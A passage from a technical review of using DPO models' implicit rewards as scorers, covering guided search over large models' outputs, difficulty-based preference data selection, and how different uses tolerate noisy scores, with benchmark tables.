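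The small models don't need the same vocabulary as the large one, because the search can convert the text from one to the other. It doesn't need the large model's probabilities either, so it works with models available only through an online service. In the table, the scorer is Zephyr 7B Beta with its reference model, and best-of-n uses the same score and the same number of samples as the search. The figures are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2:

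| Large model | Alone | Best-of-n | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Zephyr itself won only 13.2%, so a weak chatbot can still be a useful scorer for stronger ones. DPO had raised Tülu 2 7B's length-corrected win rate by only 0.4 points, yet the implicit reward from Tülu raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's by 4.7. Ordinary beam search, which looks for the text to which the large model assigns the highest probability, brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the small models' scores.

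This is some of the best evidence for reusing a DPO model as a reward model, because neither Zephyr nor Tülu was trained to score responses, and both had to score text from other model families. Over-optimisation was also less of a risk than in reinforcement learning, since the large model wrote every continuation and the search chose among at most 16 at a time. But Zhou and colleagues never used an explicit reward model to guide the search or to pick the best of n. They used two only as an additional evaluation of the finished answers, and the scores from both indicated that the search helped.

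Scores for unfinished responses were less reliable on harder tasks. In smaller experiments with GPT-2 models as scorers, scoring the text after fewer tokens helped when the goal was a positive film review, but chunks of intermediate length worked best for summaries. A few words can reveal whether a review is positive, while the quality of a summary depends more on what comes later. The team also used the GPT-2 log-ratio as a reward for PPO on the film reviews. Giving the reward every few tokens instead of only at the end made training faster and produced reviews with higher true reward. This result is more encouraging than the PPO test with Zephyr, but the task was much simpler.

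### Choosing which preference pairs to train on

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses an existing DPO model to choose training data for other models. For each pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's, and keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest difference. The paper tested the selected data in two ways, by training an explicit reward model from Gemma 2 2B and by running DPO on a Tülu 3 8B model:

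| Dataset | Reward model on RewardBench: selected | Random 10% | All data | DPO on AlpacaEval 2: selected | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

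The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data in every case, though by only about 1 point for DPO. For reward models, training on all the data gave the best total score on three of the four datasets. Selection can also greatly weaken one skill. On the Skywork data, it cut accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section from 83.5% to 61.4%.

The paper describes the method as choosing close calls, where the implicit reward gives the two responses similar scores. But it sorts by the signed difference, so it first selects the pairs where the implicit reward scores the *rejected* response furthest above the chosen one. If the implicit reward disagrees with the label on more than a tenth of the dataset, it disagrees on every selected pair. Those labels could be wrong, but then training on these pairs should have done worse than training on random pairs. The results therefore suggest that the labels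 were often right and the implicit reward wrong, in which case the method works partly by finding the implicit reward's mistakes.

The experiment's closest thing to an explicit-reward control was SDPO, which selects pairs using both a reward model's uncertainty and the policy's margin. It did worse than the implicit reward on all four datasets. Sorting the pairs by the difference in an explicit reward model's scores would have been a more direct comparison.

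### Which uses tolerate a noisy scorer

How much harm a wrong score does depends on whether it changes a training label, and on whether anything later corrects the mistake:

| Use | What a wrong score does | Explicit reward model as a control? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training pairs | Selects a less useful pair but leaves its label unchanged | Only as part of SDPO |
| Weighting tokens in Se-DPO | Emphasises the wrong words in a labelled pair | No |
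| Steering a large model | Makes one answer worse | No, only as judges of the results |
| Picking maths solutions | Makes one answer worse | Yes, including process models trained on the same solutions |
| Reinforcement learning with PRIME | Rewards a bad step until answer checks correct the scorer | Only in an uncontrolled comparison with Qwen's model |
| Self-labelling with DICE | Trains the policy, and so the next scorer, to repeat the mistake | Yes for the labels, but not for the resulting policy |

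Data selection tolerates scoring errors best because the scorer never decides which response is better. Search and best-of-n can also tolerate a fair amount of noise if the candidates are all decent and not too numerous. Self-labelling tolerates random errors better than systematic ones. If 30% of labels are wrong at random (the share that disagreed with GPT-4o in DICE's test), the right labels still outnumber the wrong ones, so training moves the policy in roughly the right direction. But if the wrong labels all favour the same fault, such as excessive length, each round makes that fault more common.
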